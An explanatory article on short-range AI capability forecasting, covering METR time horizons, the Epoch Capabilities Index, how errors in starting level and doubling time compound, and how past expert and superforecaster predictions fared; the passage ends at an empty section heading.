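# Short-Horizon Forecasting When AI Progress Is Fast and Accelerating

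## What is being forecast, and how steep is the curve?

Short-term AI forecasting means predicting, in terms that can be checked later, what AI systems will be able to do between about three months and two years from now. Companies use these forecasts to decide what to build, and governments use them to decide how soon a rule has to take effect. The lead time is the time between the day a forecast is made and the day it concerns. In most fields, a short lead time makes forecasting easier. Tomorrow's weather, for example, is easier to predict than next week's. A short lead time has lately helped less in AI, because the abilities of the best systems, on at least one widely used measure, now multiply about tenfold in a year.

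The quantity being forecast in AI usually comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers give to one AI model after another. Early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. Once models solve nearly everything on a benchmark, their scores no longer show which model is better. Researchers call this saturation, and it often happens within months. Percentage scores are also poorly suited to extrapolation because they can't exceed 100. Most of the recent argument about the speed of AI progress rests on two measures meant to avoid these problems.

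### Measuring models in hours of human work

The better known of the two comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled people doing most of them. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, writing a script to convert data between formats takes just under an hour, and rewriting a trading simulator to run much faster on graphics chips takes about eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who finished it. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no such timings.

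They then set 13 models, released between 2019 and early 2025, to work on the same tasks, about eight times each, and marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model they fitted a curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The fit supplies h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The number β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

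Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeded 80% of the time, was only about 15 minutes. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, these figures imply a success rate of about 20% on tasks of nearly four hours.

People often misread the time horizon. On its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that a two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not its chance on each one. GPT-5, with a time horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length and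 always failed on another third. The human times are also those of someone new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make fixes to METR's own code as the people who maintained it.

### Straight lines and bent ones

On ordinary graph paper, time horizons since 2019 look like a flat line followed by a wall. Forecasters therefore plot them on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. An invented example, with a time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every four months, shows the effect:

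| Months elapsed | Time horizon | Hours gained since previous row | Height on a logarithmic scale (in doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | – | 0 |
| 4 | 2 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 8 hours | 4 | 3 |
| 16 | 16 hours | 8 | 4 |
| 20 | 32 hours | 16 | 5 |

Every four months, the number of hours gained is twice the previous gain, while the height on the logarithmic scale rises by one each time. Growth therefore appears as a straight line on this scale exactly when its doubling time is constant, which is what makes it exponential.

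Superexponential growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, so its line on a logarithmic plot bends upwards. Hyperbolic growth is the extreme form, in which the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit within 40 months. Shrinking doubling times do not always lead to infinity at a finite date. If the doublings take 4 months, then 4/2, 4/3, 4/4 and so on, their total time grows without limit and the formula stays finite at every date. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic formula has to fail at some point before its date arrives.

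For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons much better than a hyperbolic curve or a straight line. But even if growth is exponential, equal multiples may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

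### One score from many tests

The second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), covers more ground. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, computes it by combining results from many benchmarks, and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which uses the same S-shaped curve as METR's:

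score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the capability of a model, D is the difficulty of a benchmark, and α reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. The method doesn't require timing humans. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so early and recent models can be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The zero point is arbitrary, and Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark.

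On this scale the best available models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. (Epoch publishes the ECI in rescaled points.) The scale behaves like a logarithmic one, so a steady gain in units corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon. When Ho and colleagues compared their scores with METR's data, each extra unit went with a time horizon about 40 times as long. A year's gain of 0.55 units therefore corresponds to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long, or a doubling about every four months. The match is good but not perfect (R² of 0.85), and a single score hides differences between types of task. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall score implied, and worse on one that used images.

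### From seven months to under four

Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time for 2019 to early 2025 at 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Using only 2024 models gave 104 days, but the team did not trust a trend based on so few points. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave the result as seven months, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". A month later, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated 135 days for 2025 models and thought progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate.

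In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks in its test from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Much of that drop came from the change in tasks rather than from anything new in AI. On the revised tasks, the estimates for two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

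The latest figure, dated 20 November 2026, is a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. Models did less well on the more open-ended work that the update also added, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The press article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a description of the tasks as about a work week long, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

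| Published | Source | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3 times |
| March 2025 | Kwa and colleagues | 2024 only | 104 days | 11 times |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | 2025 to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| January 2026 | METR | since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026 | METR | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
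| November 2026 | Kinniment and colleagues | latest update | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 10 times |

The choice of starting year and tasks changes the estimated doubling time by more than the supposed change from one edition to the next, so the table does not support reading the sequence of seven, four and 3.6 months as a steady decline. The November estimate is shorter than METR's January figure for models since 2023 but longer than its January figure for models since 2024. Calculating from the end points gives another value. Going from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours twenty months later takes nearly five doublings, or one every 4.2 months, though this also compares results from different sets of tasks.

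The evidence does look solid that growth since 2024 has been much faster than the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error in those timings could still shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The ECI, which uses no human timings, sped up at about the same point. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) notes that the ECI's slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering).

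### Who makes the forecasts

Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. They typically assign probabilities to narrowly worded questions, such as whether any model will pass a given score on a given benchmark by 31 December. Expert panels, which may include economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers, answer similar questions. Surveys put broader questions to far more people, such as the year in which machines will outdo humans at some job. Company leaders tend to predict "powerful" or "general" AI within a certain number of years. They have seen models that outsiders haven't, but they also have a commercial interest, and it is often hard to say what would prove their predictions wrong.

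People who build quantitative models of AI progress rely heavily on METR's time-horizon series. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's more critical article *Against the METR graph*. The simplest model extends the trend line. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues did this and projected that time horizons would pass one month of human work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the time horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 167 hours in September 2027.

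A careful forecast gives a range as well as a best guess. On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance each of a result below about 15 hours or above about 40. Seven weeks later, she thought this forecast was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

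Cotra was forecasting less than a year ahead, and she knew the data as well as almost anyone. Wars, new laws, a chip shortage or a discovery that changes how people build AI could upset a forecast about 2040, but few of these are likely to overturn one for next December. The short-range forecast is hard because the curve is steep. When the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, a modest mistake about the doubling time or about where the best model stands today becomes a large mistake in hours. Today's level is easy to get wrong. Cotra points out that METR's 95% confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the latest growth rate, that range covers about thirteen months of progress. Some questions about 2040 are easier. One can be fairly sure that AI will manage week-long software tasks by then, and still be unable to place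 next December's time horizon within a factor of three.

The slope itself could also become unstable through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared in November 2026 with most of its key evidence redacted at Anthropic's request. According to Newsroom America's summary, it found that AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company.

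## Why does a steep curve spoil forecasts only months ahead?

The simplest forecast of a time horizon takes today's value and lets it double at a fixed rate:

h(t) = h0 · 2^(t/T)

Here h0 is the time horizon on the day the forecast starts, t is the lead time and T is the doubling time. A forecaster can have the wrong h0 or the wrong T, or growth may not follow this curve.

If h0 is wrong by some factor, the forecast is wrong by that same factor at every lead time. An error in T compounds:

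true value ÷ forecast = 2^(t/T_true − t/T_assumed)

A wrong curve may cause no visible error for months and then cause a larger one than either of the other two mistakes. The table gives the factor by which a forecast is too low.

| Mistake | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level 1.5 times too low | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| T assumed to be 4.2 months, really 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
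| T assumed to be 7 months, really 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 9.4 |
| T assumed to stay at 3.6 months, really 10% shorter with each doubling | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 14 |

On a steeper curve, each month covers a larger share of a doubling, so an error in the doubling time distorts the forecast sooner. If the true doubling time is 3.6 months and a forecaster assumes 4.2, the estimate is a sixth too long, and after a year the forecast is 28% too low. For a technology that doubles every 24 months, the same proportional error, assuming 28 months, makes the forecast only 5% too low after a year.

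### Starting from the wrong place

A starting level can be wrong because it is old. If the figure is three months out of date, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 2^(3/7), or 1.35, when the doubling time T is 7 months, and by 2^(3/3.6), or 1.78, when T is 3.6 months. A three-month delay is ordinary because companies use models internally before releasing them, evaluators need time to run their tests, and a survey can take more than three months to be published.

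Ajeya Cotra described one example on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She registered her forecasts for 2025 on 13 December 2024, and about a week later OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, from about 2% to about 24%. Her FrontierMath forecast turned out too low, although she had guessed too high on nearly every other benchmark in the batch.

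She also had to predict the annualised revenue of the leading AI companies, meaning December's revenue times twelve. She multiplied the survey's 2024 baseline of about $4.5 billion by the growth she expected and got $17 billion. The survey's organisers put the outcome at $30.5 billion. A friend who looked into it told her the true baseline was probably nearer $6.4 billion, which would have raised her forecast to $24 billion with the same growth multiple. If the friend is right, more than half of her error (on a logarithmic scale) came from the baseline and the rest from her growth multiple.

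Recent measurements can be wrong too. METR times only the people who succeed at a task, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that equals about six to nine weeks of progress. An error like this shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope, so a forecaster can have the doubling time right and still get the time horizon wrong at every date.

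### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, when Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, the best measured model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% confidence interval that METR gave for it on the tasks then in use ran from under 2 hours to 21 hours. If that interval is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, its middle 60% spans a factor of nearly three. Cotra's whole range for December, from a 20th percentile of 15 hours to an 80th of 40, also spanned a factor of just under three, and it had to cover a year of unknown growth as well. (Part of the measurement error would cancel if METR used the same tasks in December, but she expected the tasks to change.)

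In a March post, Cotra explained how she had reached her median. She rounded the starting value to five hours and assumed two doublings a year, a rule of thumb slightly faster than METR's long-run trend. That gave 20 hours, which she raised to 24 because growth seemed to have sped up. She had not worked out what the faster trends implied. The first column of results below follows her later calculation, which counts growth from the start of January. The second counts from 24 November 2025, when Anthropic released the model. Cotra noticed only while writing the post that she should have used this earlier date.

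| Trend | Doubling time | End of 2026, counting from January | End of 2026, counting from 24 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2024, as Cotra gives it | 3.8 months | 43 hours | 53 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours | 68 hours |

The five-week slip in the start date adds 13% on the slow trend and 27% on the fastest, but the choice of trend matters far more. Going from 5 hours to 24 in a year requires a doubling time of 5.3 months, and even reaching her 80th percentile of 40 hours requires one of 4 months. Both faster trends gave numbers above that percentile.

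Her median was still a reasonable reading of the evidence she had. METR's trend for models since 2023 was then one doubling every 165 days, which turns 5 hours into 23 in a year. Two weeks later, the revised tasks lowered the estimated doubling time to 131 days, which gives 35 hours. METR's 95% interval for the new estimate, 107 to 161 days, corresponds to 24 to 53 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 arrived in February, about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR first put the model's time horizon at 14.5 hours, then found a bug in its modelling and lowered the estimate to about 12. Counting from November, the seven-month trend would have reached 12 hours in mid-August and the 3.5-month trend in early April. Cotra did not take the number literally, because the tests included few long tasks and people had completed and timed only five of the 19 she counted as longer than eight hours. She gave more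 weight to the results on those 19 tasks, of which the model solved 14 at least once in about six attempts and four every time.

She attributes the miss mostly to the older rule of thumb being more salient, even though she knew that time horizons had doubled about every 3.5 months during 2025. She concluded that she would have done better to forecast the next year from the previous year alone instead of the previous seven. In the same January post, she had in effect done this for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score was 154 and had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year, and her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 169. Her time-horizon forecast instead used something close to the long-run slope. Others also forecast too little progress, including Todd (2026), who gave "continuation of trend" numbers for the end of 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone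 underestimated it*.

In March Cotra guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year on software tasks like METR's, if METR could still measure them. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is much closer to her January median. But METR had moved to new and harder tasks, so the result doesn't show that she was right the first time. If Opus 4.6 stood at 12 hours in February and time horizons then doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would have reached about 75 hours by 20 November. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, they would have reached 33. So the January number may turn out close because she assumed too little growth but started from a level that the newer tasks might have put lower, and the two errors cancelled.

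### What a short record costs

Using only the latest year has a price of its own, which statisticians can calculate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived how forecast errors should grow when someone extends the trend in a technology's cost. They modelled the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by a fixed average amount μ plus a random shock, and the shock stays in the series for good. The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes, calls the estimate μ̂, and extends it τ years ahead. The error is then

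error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (sum of the τ shocks still to come)

The first term comes from misjudging the slope and grows in step with the lead time. The shocks partly cancel one another, so their sum typically grows only as the square root of the lead time. Squared and averaged, the two give a variance of the logarithmic error proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The formula also has a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3) in front, because the forecaster must estimate the size of the shocks too. That factor is close to 1 unless m is small.

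The second term's share of the total variance is τ/(m + τ), whether time is measured in years or months. For a forecast one year ahead, a misjudged slope accounts for an eighth of the variance with a seven-year record, 40% with an eighteen-month record, and half with a one-year record. If the trend broke in mid-2024, AI forecasters had roughly eighteen months of relevant data in January 2026, because earlier data described a slower process. A misjudged slope therefore matters within a year after a recent break, although in most fields it becomes the main concern only decades ahead.

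The slope estimate in this method, μ̂, is also fragile because it depends only on the first and last points of the record. The points between them cancel out. One unusual model at the end of a short record can therefore skew the entire forecast.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and industrial chemicals. They made more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates, each looking up to 20 years ahead and based only on the preceding five yearly changes. Errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, though the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple version implied. Shocks tended to come in runs, with one good year following another, and a version of the model that allowed for this matched the data well.

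Farmer and Lafond also found that forecast errors kept shrinking as they lengthened the record, up to the 16 yearly changes they tried. Their data did contain trend breaks, but these were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. For an ordinary technology, then, Cotra's lesson would be bad advice, and the seven-year trend would be the better guide. Her lesson is right only if the slope of AI progress really has changed. But Farmer and Lafond also note that squared errors can grow faster than τ² when μ itself varies over time.

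Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. The size of a typical yearly shock rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement (R² of 0.87). Milk production in the United States became about 2% cheaper a year, with shocks of about 2%. The cost of DNA sequencing more than halved each year, and a typical shock could double it or halve it again. Time horizons are growing far faster than anything in that sample, and they measure capability rather than cost, so forecasters can't simply use the fitted line to estimate AI's shocks. Farmer and Lafond offered two possible explanations for the pattern. Investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or fast improvement may tend to amplify fluctuations. The second explanation would apply directly to AI.

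Measuring progress against something other than time does not help much, at least for forecasting costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with ones based on cumulative production, using the same formula as a benchmark. The production-based forecasts were only slightly better, and both kinds usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

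### If each doubling is quicker than the last

So far we have assumed that the doubling time is unknown but constant. It could also shrink, either because AI progress is accelerating or because of the unit of measurement. Cotra describes how the unit alone could have this effect. Counting every mention of a horse in *Anna Karenina* might take one person ten hours, but 300 people with a page each could finish in a minute. METR chose tasks that people can't easily split up like this, but a month-long software project is much easier to divide than a one-hour debugging job. If most very long projects are bundles of shorter ones, an AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size. Its measured time horizon would then rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly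 might itself take two months, but she thought the effect could begin in 2026.

Task length in human time has been an uneven measure of difficulty before. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If a model improved at a steady rate, its time horizon would rise quickly through that range and then more slowly. A forecaster who fitted a trend to that range would therefore overestimate later growth.

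The arithmetic of a shrinking doubling time is simple. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After n doublings the time elapsed is

t = 3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 36 × (1 − 0.9^n)

However large n becomes, t never reaches 36, so the formula diverges at 36 months. Solving for n gives the number of doublings completed by month t:

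n = ln(1 − t/36) / ln 0.9

| Months elapsed | Length of a doubling that starts then | Doublings so far | Doublings if T had stayed at 3.6 months | Ratio of the two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.0 months | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| 12 | 2.4 months | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 1.8 months | 6.6 | 5.0 | 3 |
| 24 | 1.2 months | 10.4 | 6.7 | 14 |
| 30 | 0.6 months | 17.0 | 8.3 | about 400 |

Starting from 27 hours, the constant doubling time leads to about 270 hours after one year, and the shrinking one leads to about 390. After two years, the constant doubling time gives about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time human work, while the shrinking one gives about 37,000 hours, or more than 18 years of full-time work.

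The first year's result will do little to show a forecaster which curve is right, because the two differ by a factor of only 1.4, much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single recent model. By the time the curves are far enough apart to tell, the forecast for the following year has already gone badly wrong. The date at which the formula diverges also depends heavily on how quickly the doubling time shrinks. The formula diverges after 72 months if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, and after 24 months if each takes 15% less.

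### Dates can be easier to forecast than levels

The first formula can be turned round to give the time at which the time horizon crosses some threshold X:

t = T · log2(X/h0)

If the estimated starting level is wrong by a factor of two, the predicted date for reaching a given level moves by exactly one doubling time. That is 3.6 months at the current rate, compared with two years for a technology that doubles every two years. So although a steep curve makes it hard to predict the level on a given day, it makes it easier to predict when a given level will arrive.

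If the time horizon starts at 5 hours with Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and doubles every 107 to 161 days, METR's interval for the doubling time, it would be between 28 and 68 hours on 31 December 2026. It would cross 40 hours, a working week, between October 2026 and March 2027. A company deciding whether to plan for week-long AI tasks in its next budget could use that range of dates, but it would learn little from the December range about what the models could do by then.

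*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, projects when fitted trends will reach a workday, a workweek, a month and a year of skilled human work. It calculates ranges for these dates by refitting the trend 10,000 times to random resamplings of the models. The ranges reflect which models were in the data but leave out uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks, so they are too narrow.

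Forecasting a date loses its advantage as the threshold moves further away, because an error in T adds up over every doubling. Under the same assumptions as before, the time horizon crosses 2,000 hours, a working year, between June 2028 and September 2029. The scenario *AI 2027* made this kind of error, though in the opposite direction from Cotra. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The scenario had AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

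A change in the shape of the curve can cause larger errors. If growth levels off at 35 hours, a forecast of 40 hours for December is nearly right, but a forecast of when 40 hours will be reached may never come true. If doublings keep getting shorter, the dates of all the high thresholds fall close together just before the formula diverges, but that could be two, three or six years away, depending on how fast the doubling time shrinks, which nobody has measured well. Forecasts that include such feedback can change a lot after one piece of news. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical pace, he and his co-authors all expected it in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

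### Where short-range and long-range uncertainty meet

Forecasts about 2040 or 2050 are uncertain mainly because the process may change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) states that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. A better estimate of this year's doubling time does little to narrow that uncertainty.

Misjudged growth rates damage long-range forecasts as well as short-range ones. Bio Anchors, Cotra's much earlier attempt to date the arrival of human-level AI by comparing computers with brains, looked decades ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relays a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms).

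The two kinds of uncertainty merge when AI advances enough in a couple of years for the process driving its progress to change. At one doubling every seven months, two years bring 3.4 doublings. At one every 3.6 months, they bring 6.7, which would have taken nearly four years at the older rate. If the doubling time keeps shrinking along the projected curve, they bring 10.4, which would have taken about six. Some events that break trends depend on how far AI has advanced, such as a training method no longer producing gains or AI beginning to do much of the research. Faster progress makes these events happen sooner, but elections, court cases and power station construction still take about as long as they ever did.

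Even a correct forecast of AI capability may tell us less about what will happen than it used to. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who extrapolated straight lines on logarithmic graphs predicted AI's capabilities well but did worse on politics, the economy and culture, which increasingly shape what happens with AI. A forecast for late 2028 has to allow for both a misjudged slope and a change of regime, and another year of time-horizon data would mainly help with the slope.

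## How far off have recent forecasts been, and why?

Most recent forecasts of AI capability have been too low, some by years. But one large survey came close on several benchmarks, and one well-known scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. In an earlier contest, run in 2021 by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, professional forecasters also badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). They underestimated it again in his follow-up contest for 2023, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts.

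### A tournament in 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of them were known, up to about three years after the forecasts were made.

Four of the settled questions asked how AI would do on particular tests. In its review of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong...*, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

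| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, though they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Superforecasters expected less technological change than experts in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate but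 less accurate on AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual participants did no better than two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the current trend continues. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favours these rules.

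### The survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people did. AI Digest recruited them through X and its own newsletter, so they were not a representative sample. Nearly three quarters claimed some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their forecasts with the outcomes.

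| Question | Level at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real Python software) | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer desktop) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
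| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

This is a good record on benchmarks. Participants could also give a range they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of those ranges contained it, which is almost perfect calibration, but only 58% did for revenue.

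For the near-exact result on RE-Bench, Epoch AI took the outcome from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and it thinks other models might have scored higher. On FrontierMath, the other near-exact result, the median forecast before OpenAI announced o3 was about 30% below the final score, and the median after the announcement was about 10% above it. The overall median of 40% fell between the two.

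Forecasters did less well on consequences. They expected public concern to grow more than fourfold, but it grew by about half. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, but it did.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has answered a new set of questions roughly every month since June 2025. Its 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). According to the institute, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

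In the panel's first months, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, and says he was more bullish than most. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it was 94% by September 2026.

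Part of that last jump came from repairs to the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June the group dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Scores then rose across the board. On the hardest tier, GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% without any change to the model, according to the consultancy Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

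The September score almost certainly comes from the corrected test, so it isn't fully comparable with what Todd was forecasting. If a third of the test's answers had stayed wrong, a model able to solve 94% of the sound problems would have scored about 63%. That is still twice his forecast, with three months of the year left. The survey's forecast nearly matched the actual score of 40.7%, but that score came from the faulty test. It could have meant around 60% on a sound test, if the errors fell evenly across the problems that models could and couldn't solve, so the forecasters probably underestimated the models' ability.

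A programming benchmark gave a similar result with a shorter lead time. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median LEAP expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the score at the end of 2025 at 53%, when he had forecast 23% for the end of 2026. However, the set of problems was tiny. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, it had 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them.

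LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon are the most useful, because the panel made them when the faster trend was already public. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast 6 hours, which in October he considered on track.

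### Thirty years early

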